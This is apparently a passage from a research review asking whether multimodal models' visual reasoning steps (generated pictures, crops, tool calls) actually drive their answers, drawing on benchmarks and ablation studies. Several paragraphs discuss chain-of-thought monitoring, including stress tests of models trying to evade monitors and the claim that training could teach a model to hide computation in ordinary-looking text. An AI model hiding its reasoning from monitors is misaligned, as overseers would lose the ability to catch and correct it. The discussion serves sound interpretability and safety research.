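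### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, the readable step is a list of scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applies this design to knee X-rays. One network scores features that a radiologist would recognize, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Another predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. This is arrangement A, and it lets a radiologist correct a score and see how the prediction changes. It doesn't show how the first network arrived at its scores.

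The scores can carry information that their labels don't describe. Suppose one hospital sends in more severe cases than another, and its X-rays have a slightly different contrast. If a developer trains both networks together, the first could learn to score bone spurs as 0.93 for that hospital and 0.91 for the other, and the second could learn to predict more severe arthritis at 0.93. A radiologist would read both scores as "probably bone spurs". Researchers call this leakage, and Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues examined it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021).

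Rounding every score to yes or no leaves less room for hidden information, but twenty such scores still allow about a million combinations. A generated picture has far more room, because many different sequences of image tokens would look the same to a person. So a model could rely on details no one would notice, even if it had to answer from its own picture alone.

### View Dropout

In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model use its generated pictures by limiting the direct path from input to answer during training. They gave BAGEL, a unified multimodal model, two overlapping views of a room and questions such as which side of the sofa the lamp is on. The model learned to generate a picture, such as a panorama joining the two views, before answering. As with MVoT, ordinary training does not make the answer depend on the picture, because the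 model can answer from the original views.

Their method, View Dropout, hides a rectangle covering half of one view from the answer. It works through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on other tokens. The model computes a score for each pair of tokens, adds a number from a table called a mask, and converts the result into a weight. View Dropout sets

$$M_{qk} = -\infty \quad \text{for } q \text{ in the answer and } k \text{ in the hidden rectangle}$$

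which makes the weight zero. The panorama's tokens can still attend to both views in full, so the panorama can supply what the answer is missing. Yang and colleagues introduce the mask gradually. They train for 500 steps without it, apply it more and more often over the next 1,500, and use it every time for the remaining 5,000. When they applied it from the start, accuracy on real-world benchmarks fell by 6.3 percentage points compared with the gradual version.

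BAGEL encodes each view twice, once for its content and once for fine detail, and the mask has to cover both versions or the answer could recover the hidden part from the unmasked one. Information may also leak through the question's tokens, which come after the views and can presumably absorb information from them. The rule above stops the answer from attending to the rectangle, but it doesn't stop those tokens from doing so, and the answer can attend to them.

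A more basic limit is that the mask exists only during training. Afterwards, the answer has access to both complete views, as in arrangement B, so any reliance on the panorama is a learned habit. Yang and colleagues tested for this by letting the model generate its panorama and then blocking the answer from attending to it. They divided the questions in one benchmark, MMSI, into six categories. With ordinary training, the model's score changed by less than two points in every category, so its answers barely depended on the panoramas. The model trained with View Dropout lost 10.1 points on questions that call for visual comparison, such as which of two things is wider, but had no comparable loss in the other categories.

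A panorama should help most in that category, which makes the result more believable. But its p-value is 0.025, and with six categories, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 14% of the time. Blocking the panorama also hurt the View Dropout model more than the ordinary one on three of four benchmarks overall.

Average accuracy over five real-world benchmarks rose modestly, from 37.6% to 40.0%. Yang and colleagues also tried four other versions of the mask with the same gradual start, such as hiding 30% of a view or hiding parts of both, and all four did worse than using no mask. The reported gain comes from the version that did best on these benchmarks, so it may be somewhat overstated.

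View Dropout doesn't make the pictures accurate either. When the researchers gave correct panoramas to a different model, Qwen3-VL-235B, its accuracy on 720 questions rose by 10.8 points. The panoramas BAGEL generated after View Dropout training left Qwen's overall accuracy unchanged. They helped it with counting, distance and direction but made it much worse at identifying objects that appear in both views. A person who relied on these panoramas might have the same problem.

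### The argument from necessity

A different argument leaves the direct path open and holds that, for hard enough problems, it is too short. Korbak and colleagues made the argument for written traces, and Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, restate it more precisely. It has four steps:

1. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes each token in a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.
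2. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it.
3. Some problems need a longer series of operations, each depending on the one before, than the layers can perform.
4. To solve such a problem, the model must therefore carry out part of the computation through its written tokens.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much a model could do without writing by its *opaque serial depth*, the longest series of operations between two points that people can read. Each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the model can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculate a depth of at most

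$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length of a text adds only 20.

This figure is an upper limit on what the architecture permits, and the model may never come near it. The limit also leaves room for a great deal of work that the model doesn't write down. The figure can't be used to determine whether a particular problem is hard enough to force the model to write out its reasoning.

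Changing a model's architecture can greatly increase its opaque depth. If a model feeds its hidden states back into its first layer a thousand times instead of writing words, its opaque depth is a thousand times that of a single pass. This measure also depends on what counts as readable. Engels and colleagues put DiffusionGemma's opaque depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if the lists of numbers DiffusionGemma passes along are unreadable, and at 1.1 times if people can interpret them.

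Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for deciding what counts as a readable point in a trace, and it also applies to pictures. A generated picture counts if its meaning comes from the ways people use images, as the model learned them in its initial training. The rule also requires that later training not send error signals back through the picture, since this could adjust its patches to carry information unrelated to how they look. Latent visual steps would not count as readable points under this rule.

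The rule lets a developer assess a design before training it because it ignores how the traces turn out. Sheffield and colleagues would therefore still count a written trace as readable if ordinary training had turned it into gibberish. They acknowledge this limitation and present their measure as an addition to direct tests of monitorability. They think GPT-6 Astra may have two or three times the depth of OpenAI's earlier models, which might help explain why it is harder to monitor, but the cause is unclear.

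There is some evidence that models cannot easily disguise reasoning steps they need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), who chose tasks that a model could do well only by writing out its reasoning. The models struggled to do these tasks while keeping a monitor from noticing what they were doing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough training to evade monitors would eventually succeed, because a transformer can hide a computation in ordinary-looking text.

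The argument shows that something in the trace must carry part of the computation, but when a trace mixes words and pictures, the words could carry that part without the pictures. To show that a model needs its pictures, researchers would have to find a task that it can do with them but not with words alone.

### Easy tasks

The argument does not cover easy problems, where experiments suggest that models often do not need their steps. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024. They took its correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics and 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning problems.

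The two sets involved different kinds of alteration, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems. This produced wrong answers 64.5% of the time, about 16 times the rate for easy problems. Their inference that a trace carries no signal on easy tasks goes too far, because the model was free to write new steps after the altered one, and those steps may have led it to the right answer. The test shows that the model was not bound by a particular mistake. On hard problems, part of the increase may reflect a weaker ability to recover from mistakes.

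*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, using small models trained on artificial word problems for which software can check every step. One model learned from traces that belonged to other problems, so it wrote about quantities unrelated to the question. It still solved nearly every problem that took up to four operations. Its accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen, not far above the 15% it could have scored by always answering zero. A model trained on the correct traces solved 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems. This fits the necessity argument well. An irrelevant trace does little harm when the layers can compute the answer without it, but the longer problems require steps that hold the intermediate results.

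A drop in accuracy when the trace is removed does not prove that its words mattered, because the trace may have helped only by allowing more computation. Barez and colleagues discuss work by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed after researchers added rows of dots. Identical dots cannot pass on an intermediate result, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that even when changing a step changes the answer, the model may not have relied on the trace alone.

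### Rudin, Barez, Korbak and Kambhampati

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) would avoid the problem by replacing opaque models with interpretable ones. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and people suffer for those errors when the decision concerns bail or medical treatment. Rudin adds that an interpretable model is often just as accurate as an opaque one, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as a person's age or number of previous convictions.

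This last premise is much harder to defend for photographs and open-ended language. Barez and colleagues point to transformers in which training sets most of the connections to zero to make the remaining ones easier to trace. To match an ordinary language model, such a transformer would have to be far larger, which they call impractical at present.

Barez and colleagues themselves argue that a written trace is not an explanation unless someone has tested it. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

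- **Causal relevance:** changing a step, for instance to its opposite, can change the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer results from the steps, and not from some other factor that they conceal.
- **Completeness:** the steps disclose every critical factor.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Barez and colleagues then cite cases in which traces fail one or more of these. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of memorized lookup, but when researchers asked how, it described the digit-carrying method taught in school. They expect such failures to persist because a transformer computes along many routes at once, while a trace describes one at a time.

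They call their four conditions jointly necessary but also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. They are surely right about soundness, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include the bad reasoning. Completeness is more contentious. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace may leave out an influence and still describe the rest of the computation correctly.

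The practical complaint is easier to accept. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify extracts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it judged that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful. It judged the same of 14 of the 35 medical papers. Barez and colleagues do not want people to stop reading traces, which they consider useful for communication and monitoring.

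Korbak and colleagues also defend monitoring, and their case rests on weaker premises than explaining the model would require. On hard tasks, the model has to write down some of its reasoning, and its words should keep roughly their usual meaning because it learned them from human text. That is enough for a monitor to catch some bad behaviour. They call this opportunity to monitor fragile because new architectures or further training could undermine either premise.

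*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. It also finds that developers can train models to write more informative traces, including models whose traces have become less useful to monitors. It is unknown whether the improvement would survive continued training.

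Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, questions whether people should read traces as records of reasoning at all. Puduppully, Kambhampati and their colleagues point out that training usually rewards a trace for leading to a correct answer, whether or not the trace is a valid derivation. In one experiment, they shuffled a tenth of the words and symbols in the sentences of the training traces. A model trained on these traces was as accurate as one trained on clean traces, even on problems longer than any in its training, although none of its traces passed the validity check. A checker this strict would reject some traces that a patient person could still follow, so the result is better evidence about the traces' validity than about their usefulness to a reader.

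The model trained only on clean traces is more troubling. On the longest problems, 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Puduppully and colleagues say these results do not establish whether the traces were faithful, or that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

Korbak and colleagues could accept all of this, because a monitor looking for a plan to cheat does not need a valid derivation, although a person checking the answer does. These invalid traces also became more common on longer problems, where the necessity argument gives the most reason to think that the model was using what it wrote.

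## Accuracy comparisons: whether visual steps lead to more right answers

If a model needs pictures to reason, there should be problems it can solve with them but not without them. Researchers look for such problems by giving a model the same questions with and without visual steps and comparing its accuracy. Some supply pictures they know to be correct, while others have the model make its own. The two kinds of experiment often give opposite results.

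### What written reasoning does for questions about images

Written reasoning is the usual baseline, and it helps little on questions that depend mainly on seeing. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared immediate answers with step-by-step ones on 12 kinds of task, using 14 models not trained to reason at length. On average, writing out the steps raised performance by 6.1% in mathematics and 4.9% on questions about several images, but lowered it by 4.8% in counting objects and 4.6% in locating them.

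To find where models went wrong, Jin and colleagues split problems into questions that require the image and questions that don't. For a geometry problem, the visual question might be how two triangles are related (they are similar), and the non-visual question might be which equation follows from this. Models did about 20% worse on the visual questions. They also became less likely to re-examine the image as a trace went on.

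These were older models such as GPT-4.1, but somewhat newer ones had a similar problem. In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 on visual puzzles at low and high reasoning settings. GPT-5.1 used about 13 times as many reasoning tokens at the high setting, but neither model's accuracy changed much. Adding a new picture partway through a trace might help in a way that adding words can't, because it puts visual information next to the step that uses it.

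### Correct pictures supplied by the researchers

*When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIRA, a test made up of 546 problems that people would normally solve by drawing. One problem shows two sets of points with red dots scattered among them. The model has to imagine a rubber band stretched around each set and count the red dots that fall inside both bands.

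The researchers posed each problem three ways: with the question and image alone, with an instruction to reason in writing, and with that instruction plus correct intermediate pictures. For the dots, the extra picture showed both outlines already drawn.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Written reasoning with supplied pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.5% | 17.2% | 25.9% |
| o3 | 16.4% | 14.1% | 23.4% |
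| GPT-5-mini | 13.7% | 12.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9% | 13.8% | 18.9% |
| BAGEL | 7.5% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Janus-Pro | 4.9% | 8.9% | 7.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the pictures raised scores by an average of 33.7% in relative terms, but the absolute gain is small. Their example is a rise from 12.2% to 16.3%, or about 22 more problems out of 546. Janus-Pro, a unified model, gained 46.9% by the same measure, which comes to about a dozen more problems, and it did better still with written reasoning and no pictures. These scores date from November 2025 and are a poor guide to how current models would do.

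Most of the improvement came from physics problems, where the average for the commercial models rose from 20.7% with written reasoning to 40.0% with pictures. On puzzles, the average rose from 9.1% to 10.5%.

A supplied picture can also complete much of the task for the model. Once someone has drawn the two outlines, only the counting is left. To test whether words could help as much, Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for each type of task. These raised the commercial models' average by 1.4 points, compared with 4.7 for the pictures, and they concluded that some steps need visual information that text can't fully capture. But the comparison is uneven, because the instructions described how to proceed while the pictures showed the result. Listing the corners of each outline in words would have been a fairer test.

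A picture can help a great deal without containing any of the solution. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, used six kinds of planning puzzle:

- **Maze:** find a way to the goal.
- **Sokoban:** push a box onto a target.
- **Path:** name the letters along a route.
- **Onet:** clear a board by removing matching pairs of fruit.
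- **Parking:** slide vehicles aside so that a red car can leave.
- **Klotski:** slide blocks around a crowded board until a large one reaches its goal.

They made 100 puzzles of each kind and sorted them into easy, medium and hard by the length of the shortest solution. The models had to write out complete solutions, so they could not succeed by guessing from a short list of options. Software checked every move.

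The supplied picture was the original with red grid lines and a coordinate label on every cell. Qwen3.6-Plus solved none of the hard mazes with written reasoning alone and 98% with the grid. On hard Sokoban puzzles, the grid raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 2% to 58%. But GPT-5.4 already solved 74% of the hard mazes without the grid, and adding it made almost no difference (72%).

Zhu and colleagues also tested a setup closer to what people usually mean by reasoning in pictures, in which the model chose one move at a time and software showed it the new board after each move. Although every picture was correct, GPT-5.4's accuracy on hard mazes fell from 74% to zero in this setup. The pictures may not have caused the drop, because the procedure also forced the model to commit to each move before planning the rest. An updated board can help in Onet, where every removal opens up new connections.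 Gemini 3.1 Pro solved no medium Onet puzzles when it reasoned in words, but it solved 70% when it saw a new picture after each removal.

Coordinates also appear in the work of Zeller and colleagues, who avoided puzzles that are easy to put into words. Their test has five kinds of puzzle. A model must pick the pieces that fill an outline, fold a hinged chain of shapes to match an outline, predict where the holes will be in a folded and punched sheet of paper, free a red car from a crowded lot (Rush Hour), or restore a scrambled photograph by sliding its tiles. The Rush Hour vehicles stand at odd angles and off any grid. Each kind of puzzle has five levels, from one step to five, with 30 puzzles per level.

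The researchers gave image-generating models a sequence of correct pictures leading to the solution. In the outline-filling task, where the pictures show the right pieces going into place one by one, the two Gemini models did much better than chance and better than their text-only counterparts. On the hinged shapes and folded paper, the correct pictures only brought them level with those counterparts. On Rush Hour and the sliding tiles, the Gemini models still didn't reliably beat chance.

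That last result is striking because a person could read the moves straight off the pictures. Related text-only models can plan well enough. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the Rush Hour image with a list of each vehicle's position, size and direction of travel, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people looking at the picture. The models had difficulty extracting usable positions from the image. Grid lines with labelled cells help with this, which may be why Zhu and colleagues found such large gains from them. If so, the grid helps by making the image easier to put into words, and most of the reasoning still takes place in the text.

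### Pictures the model makes for itself

In ordinary use, nobody supplies the model with correct pictures, so Zeller and colleagues compared text-only reasoning with reasoning in which the model generated its own pictures. For Gemini 2.5, they queried a single image-generating model and separated the answers that came with pictures from those that didn't. For Gemini 3, they compared two different releases, so the difference could partly reflect how Google trained each one. The picture-making versions often did worse in both comparisons, and by the fifth level every model was at or below chance. By contrast, five doctoral students given 30 seconds per puzzle solved more than 60% of the hardest Rush Hour puzzles.

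Mistakes accumulated from one picture to the next. Cars appeared or vanished, and new exits opened in the walls of the lot. Zeller and colleagues used software to work out which moves the pictures showed, and checked those separately from the moves in the written answer. At the easiest level, about half of the puzzles solved in at least one form were solved in only one. Sometimes that was the written answer, but sometimes the pictures showed the car getting out when the written answer was wrong.

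This is better evidence about faithfulness than the accuracy scores are. If the model had read its answers off the pictures, the answers and pictures should mostly have been right or wrong together. The software was lenient about visual errors, which may have exaggerated the disagreement at the easiest level but probably doesn't explain all of it. From the second level on, the written answers were correct for many puzzles that the pictures failed to solve, so anyone who checked only the pictures would have rejected those correct answers.

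Zeller and colleagues also trained two systems on Rush Hour to reason with latent visual steps, along with versions that reasoned only in text. One system, Mirage, solved 26.7% of the fourth-level puzzles with latent steps and 40.0% without them, but at the third level it did slightly better with them (50.0% against 43.3%). Each level had 30 puzzles, so these differences are four puzzles and two puzzles. The other system did no better with latent steps at any level. So far, unreadable visual steps don't seem to improve accuracy much either.

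Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, compared more than 30 models on 3,000 questions about charts, geometry, physics, puzzles, optical illusions and other subjects. Their design separates two effects that simpler comparisons run together. Training a model to generate images may change how well it understands them, even if it never draws anything while answering. Drawing a picture first may then change the result again. With *B* for the original vision-language model and *U* for the unified model built on it, the two effects are

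$$\Delta_{\text{training}} = \text{acc}(U_{\text{direct}}) - \text{acc}(B)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{picture}} = \text{acc}(U_{\text{picture first}}) - \text{acc}(U_{\text{direct}})$$

Suppose the original model answers 50% of the questions correctly, the unified model 45%, and the unified model with its own pictures 48%. The pictures add three points, although the system still scores two points below the original model. In one part of the paper, Wen and colleagues define the second effect by subtracting the unified model's score without pictures, but elsewhere they subtract the original model's score, which would hide the three-point gain.

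Unified models generally did worse than the models they were built on even when they answered directly. Drawing a picture first typically lowered their accuracy further, even though the researchers had chosen questions where a picture seemed likely to help. They did find consistent gains on some spatial questions, on illusions, and on puzzles that take several rounds.

A much stronger image generator gives a more encouraging result. Zhu and colleagues had Nano Banana 2, Google's image model, add the grid and coordinates to the puzzles itself. They also had it draw the board after each move, or draw the whole solution onto the original image. These are its scores on the easy puzzles, of which there were 20 of each kind:

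| Puzzle | Words only | Own grid | Own picture after each move | Own drawing of the solution | Supplied grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 35% | 55% | 10% | 15% | 85% |
| Sokoban | 20% | 25% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Path | 25% | 50% | 30% | 45% | 90% |
| Onet | 35% | 70% | 15% | 25% | 100% |
| Parking | 10% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Klotski | 10% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Average | 22.5% | 45% | 15% | 17.5% | 72.5% |

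The model's average accuracy doubled when it drew its own grid but fell when it drew the moves or the solution. This is unfortunate for anyone who hopes to follow a model's reasoning in pictures, because the grid shows only where things are, while drawings of the moves or the solution would have shown the plan.

The last column bears on why self-made pictures so often fail. Zhu and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is understanding pictures rather than making them. They tested eight open unified models on the six puzzles, and a model did worse with its own grid than with a supplied one in only 12 of the 48 combinations. But most of these models scored zero or close to it in both conditions, so a better drawing would not have been enough. They may still have understood the picture, since a model that can't plan a route will fail however well it reads the grid. Drawing clearly mattered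 for the models that could do some of the puzzles. Nano Banana 2 gained another 27.5 points from a correct grid, and LongCat-Next, the best open model on mazes, went from 20% to 60%.

To separate drawing from reading, the researchers had one model solve easy mazes with pictures from another source. The solver was supposed to receive the maze with a grid on it, and in some runs received something else:

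| Extra picture | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None (words only) | 25% | 70% |
| Random noise | 8.3% | 60% |
| A picture from a different puzzle | 5% | 15% |
| Grid drawn by Qwen-Image-Edit | 26.6% | 58.3% |
| Grid drawn by Nano Banana 2 | 45% | 83.3% |
| Correct grid | 90% | 100% |

A wrong but plausible picture lowered the stronger solver's accuracy far more than noise did. Qwen3.6-Plus could apparently ignore noise, but a picture of a different maze misled it even though it also had the original problem. Zhu and colleagues take this as a general pattern in which pictures help only once they are good enough, and mediocre ones can be worse than none. This would explain why drawing made most of the unified models in UniG2U-Bench less accurate.

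### The leaked number of steps

Some reported gains from drawing may be unrelated to the drawings. When Zhu and colleagues first tested pictures after each move, they followed earlier evaluations by looking up the length of the shortest solution and requiring the model to make exactly that many moves. Under this procedure, a small unified model called Show-o2 solved 56.6% of the easy Parking puzzles, compared with none when it reasoned in words.

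The researchers became suspicious when models still did surprisingly well with noise in place of every picture. Knowing when to stop is a large advantage on short puzzles. For example, if nothing stands between the red car and the exit, a model that writes "red car, right" every time will solve the puzzle as long as someone stops it at the exit.

A revised procedure required the model to estimate how many steps remained and stop when the estimate reached zero. Show-o2 then solved no Parking puzzles, and another model, LLaDA2.0-Uni, fell from 40% to zero. Of the 48 scores for the eight open models, only two stayed above zero, each at 5%.

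The correction adds a new difficulty, because a model can choose every move correctly and still fail by miscounting. Zero is therefore probably too low an estimate of how much the pictures helped. But it is hard to attribute a gain to the pictures if it disappears when the model no longer knows the length of the answer.

Zhu and colleagues name UniG2U-Bench among the evaluations that use move-by-move pictures. Wen and colleagues describe a similar procedure for mazes, jigsaws and other multi-step puzzles, in which the model alternates between a picture and a decision for each step. This procedure could leak the number of steps to the model, so their gains on these puzzles need checking. The criticism doesn't apply to their gains on optical illusions, which have no series of moves whose length could leak. It also doesn't undermine their main result, that drawing usually hurts accuracy. Nobody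 has yet rerun their puzzles with the number of steps hidden, so the size of any leak's effect is unknown.

### Agents with their tools switched off

Crops and code-made pictures avoid the problem of bad drawing, because software produces them. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, both write code to manipulate images and do calculations, and both were among the best open systems of their kind. The question about the glove was one case in a much larger comparison, which covered 15 benchmarks and three main settings:

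1. The agent works as its developers released it.
2. The same agent receives an instruction not to write code and to reason only in text.
3. A separate model, trained on data from the same source as DeepEyesV2's but with the tool calls rewritten as ordinary reasoning, answers without tools.

An agent may do badly without its tools merely because the situation is unfamiliar. The third setting avoids this problem by using a model that never had tools.

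Switching the tools off made little difference on V*, a test about small objects in large photographs. Thyme scored 82.7% with tools and 83.8% without, and DeepEyesV2 scored 82.2% with tools and 80.6% without. Differences were larger on other tests, but they went in both directions. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 lost more than eight points on TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning, and gained more than five on WeMath. The separate model without tools scored slightly higher on TreeBench than DeepEyesV2 did with them, so tools were not essential even there.

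Two systems can have the same accuracy but solve different problems. Guo and colleagues therefore checked how many of the problems each agent solved with its tools could also be solved without them. For DeepEyesV2, 93.2% were also solved in at least one of the two settings without tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

These overlaps are persuasive but need some care, because they give the side without tools two chances at every problem and average over very different benchmarks. Less than 1% of DeepEyesV2's successes depended on having tools on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, compared with 25.7% on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images. If we leave out the separate model, DeepEyesV2 without tools missed 42.7% of the MathVision problems it had solved with them. Its total score was almost the same in both settings, so it must have solved about as many new problems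 as it lost. Tools could have caused this exchange, but so could chance, since an agent that gets 28% of a test right may well get a different 28% right on another attempt.

Thyme's 96.0% is also weaker evidence than it looks because the overlap consists mostly of problems for which Thyme had tools available but didn't use them. Guo and colleagues' AI judge had only 804 traces with tool calls to label for Thyme, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2. On charts, Thyme called a tool just 16 times.

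Restricting the comparison to problems on which the agent did call a tool gives a clearer view:

| Outcome, compared with the same agent without tools | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

With tools, the agents lost about as many correct answers as they gained. Guo and colleagues also looked at the traces in which, according to the judge, the tool had supplied new and correct information and the agent had used it. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of those problems and Thyme solved 79.4%.

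Two further tests altered the agents' traces. In the *format-only* test, the researchers kept the agent's code but replaced its output, such as a cropped image, with an empty placeholder. In the *result-only* test, they deleted the code and kept its output. They then measured the accuracy of the agent's final answers on the same problems as before.

For DeepEyesV2, the code mattered more than the result. On questions about everyday scenes, the agent matched its original record on 90.0% of problems when it had the code and an empty placeholder for the result. With the result but no code, it matched on 82.8%, no better than when it had no tools. Its score on V* rose slightly when the results were blank, from 82.2% to 83.8%. Asking for a crop seems to have prepared the agent to answer, whether or not it received one. It probably did worse with a result and no code because its training had never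 shown it an image without the code that produced it. This account doesn't fit MathVerse, another set of mathematics problems, where blank results lowered its score by about four points.

Thyme showed the opposite pattern by a very small margin, with 99.4% agreement with the result alone and 99.2% with the code alone. Its answers may have changed little because there were so few tool calls to alter. The full sequence of code and result had no consistent advantage over either part alone in either agent.

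### Why the studies disagree

Visual steps help when a model fails a problem because it lacks something the picture provides, which explains much of the conflict between results. Qwen3.6-Plus could plan a route through a hard maze but couldn't reliably identify the cells, so labelling them raised its accuracy from zero to 98%. The same labels didn't help GPT-5.4 because it could already locate the cells well enough. On the hard Klotski puzzles, whose shortest solutions take 15 or more moves, none of the four commercial models scored above 2% with or without pictures.

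Difficulty therefore has to be measured relative to a particular model. In Guo and colleagues' study, agents mostly called tools on problems they could solve without them or failed even with them, so cropping an image had little room to improve accuracy. If a benchmark mixes many such problems with a few of intermediate difficulty, the average effect will be small even if the effect on those few is large.

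Zeller and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both found that models which only write text often made better use of correct pictures than unified models, which can also draw. One would hope for the opposite, but the reason may be that unified models understand images less well than the models they come from, as Wen and colleagues found. Developers might get better results by pairing a model that reads pictures well with a separate drawing program than by using one model for both. Nano Banana 2's results with its own grids show that the disadvantage is not inevitable.

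MIRA's gains show how much a person's drawing could help some models. They are an upper limit for that kind of picture only, and they don't show that the models could make such a drawing or would know which one to make.

### What a change in accuracy leaves open

Even if a model answers more questions correctly when it draws first, its pictures may not reflect how it reached its answers. The improvement may come from something else in the procedure, as it apparently did when the number of steps leaked, or from the extra computation of a longer trace. When a person made the picture, as in MIRA, the model's answer may well depend on it, but the picture records that person's work, not the model's.

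An average gain is also little help in interpreting any single trace. About 15% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 answered correctly after calling a tool were ones it got wrong without tools. Even if the tool was responsible for all of these gains, a reader looking at a correct answer and the crop above it still couldn't tell whether it was one of the 15%.

Unchanged accuracy also doesn't show that a model ignores its drawings. A model might solve 50 of 100 puzzles in words, then solve 50 again when it relies entirely on its drawings, because half of them are right. A comparison of accuracy would find no effect, although every answer in the second test depended on a picture. Qwen3.6-Plus seems to have relied on pictures in a similar way. Its accuracy fell from 70% to 15% with the wrong mazes, and it could hardly have fallen so far if the model had ignored them.

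Replacing a cropped image with one that shows something different is a better test of whether a model uses the crop than removing it. A model may use a crop when it has one and still answer correctly without it.

The replacement experiment has to record the answers themselves, not just whether they are right. Guo and colleagues' measure of agreement counts an answer as unchanged if it is wrong both before and after the replacement. An agent that first misreads a house number as 17, then answers 71 because the researchers altered the crop, would count as unaffected.

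## Corrupting the picture: whether the answer depends on it

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran replacement experiments on DeepEyes and a similar open model, Pixel-Reasoner. They altered either the crops or the text in traces the models had written, then had each model answer again from the altered trace.

With *V* for the crops, *T* for the text and *A* for the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), the two effects are

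$$\text{effect of the crops} = E[A \mid T, do(V)] - E[A \mid T, V]$$

$$\text{effect of the text} = E[A \mid V, do(T)] - E[A \mid V, T]$$

*E* is the average over all questions, which here is the accuracy. *do*(*V*) means the researchers set the crops themselves instead of using the ones the model selected. Each formula subtracts the accuracy with the original trace from the accuracy when one half of the trace is altered and the other half stays the same.

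Liu and colleagues replaced the crops with random noise. They had GPT-4o insert one mistake, such as a wrong colour, into the text and repeat it wherever the same fact came up. The mistake always supported one of the wrong options. The questions came from V* and HR-Bench, a set of very large photographs in two resolutions.

| Model and test | Original trace | Mistake in the text | Noise instead of crops |
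|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* | 89.0% | 75.9% | 88.5% |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | 76.3% | 63.0% | 75.6% |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | 70.8% | 61.8% | 71.3% |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* | 87.4% | 79.2% | 88.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | 76.1% | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | 73.7% | 70.6% | 73.0% |

The planted mistakes lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 9 to 13 points and Pixel-Reasoner's by 3 to 8. Noise never lowered either model's accuracy by as much as one point, and in three of the six tests accuracy rose slightly. On V*, DeepEyes gave one fewer correct answer out of 191 with noise.

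A revised version of the paper uses crops from the wrong part of the photograph as its main test and finds the same overall pattern. It also describes a subtler change, covering only the relevant object inside the crop, which lowered accuracy on V* by 0.5 points for DeepEyes and 1.1 for Pixel-Reasoner.

The comparison between text and pictures isn't quite fair, because a planted mistake in the text supports a particular wrong option, while noise in a picture doesn't favour any option. The equivalent change to a crop would be to repaint the object in one of the wrong colours. The table is therefore good evidence that these models could do without the crops when answering, but weaker evidence that they rely more on text than on pictures.

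### When the text already says what the crop showed

A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues kept the text fixed when they replaced the crops. Suppose a model zooms in on a glove, writes "the glove has the smooth surface of rubber" and answers "rubber". If a researcher then replaces the crop with noise, the model can still take its answer from the sentence about rubber. The measured effect would be zero even if the model had identified the material from the crop. The formula measures only the crop's direct effect on the answer, not its effect through the text.

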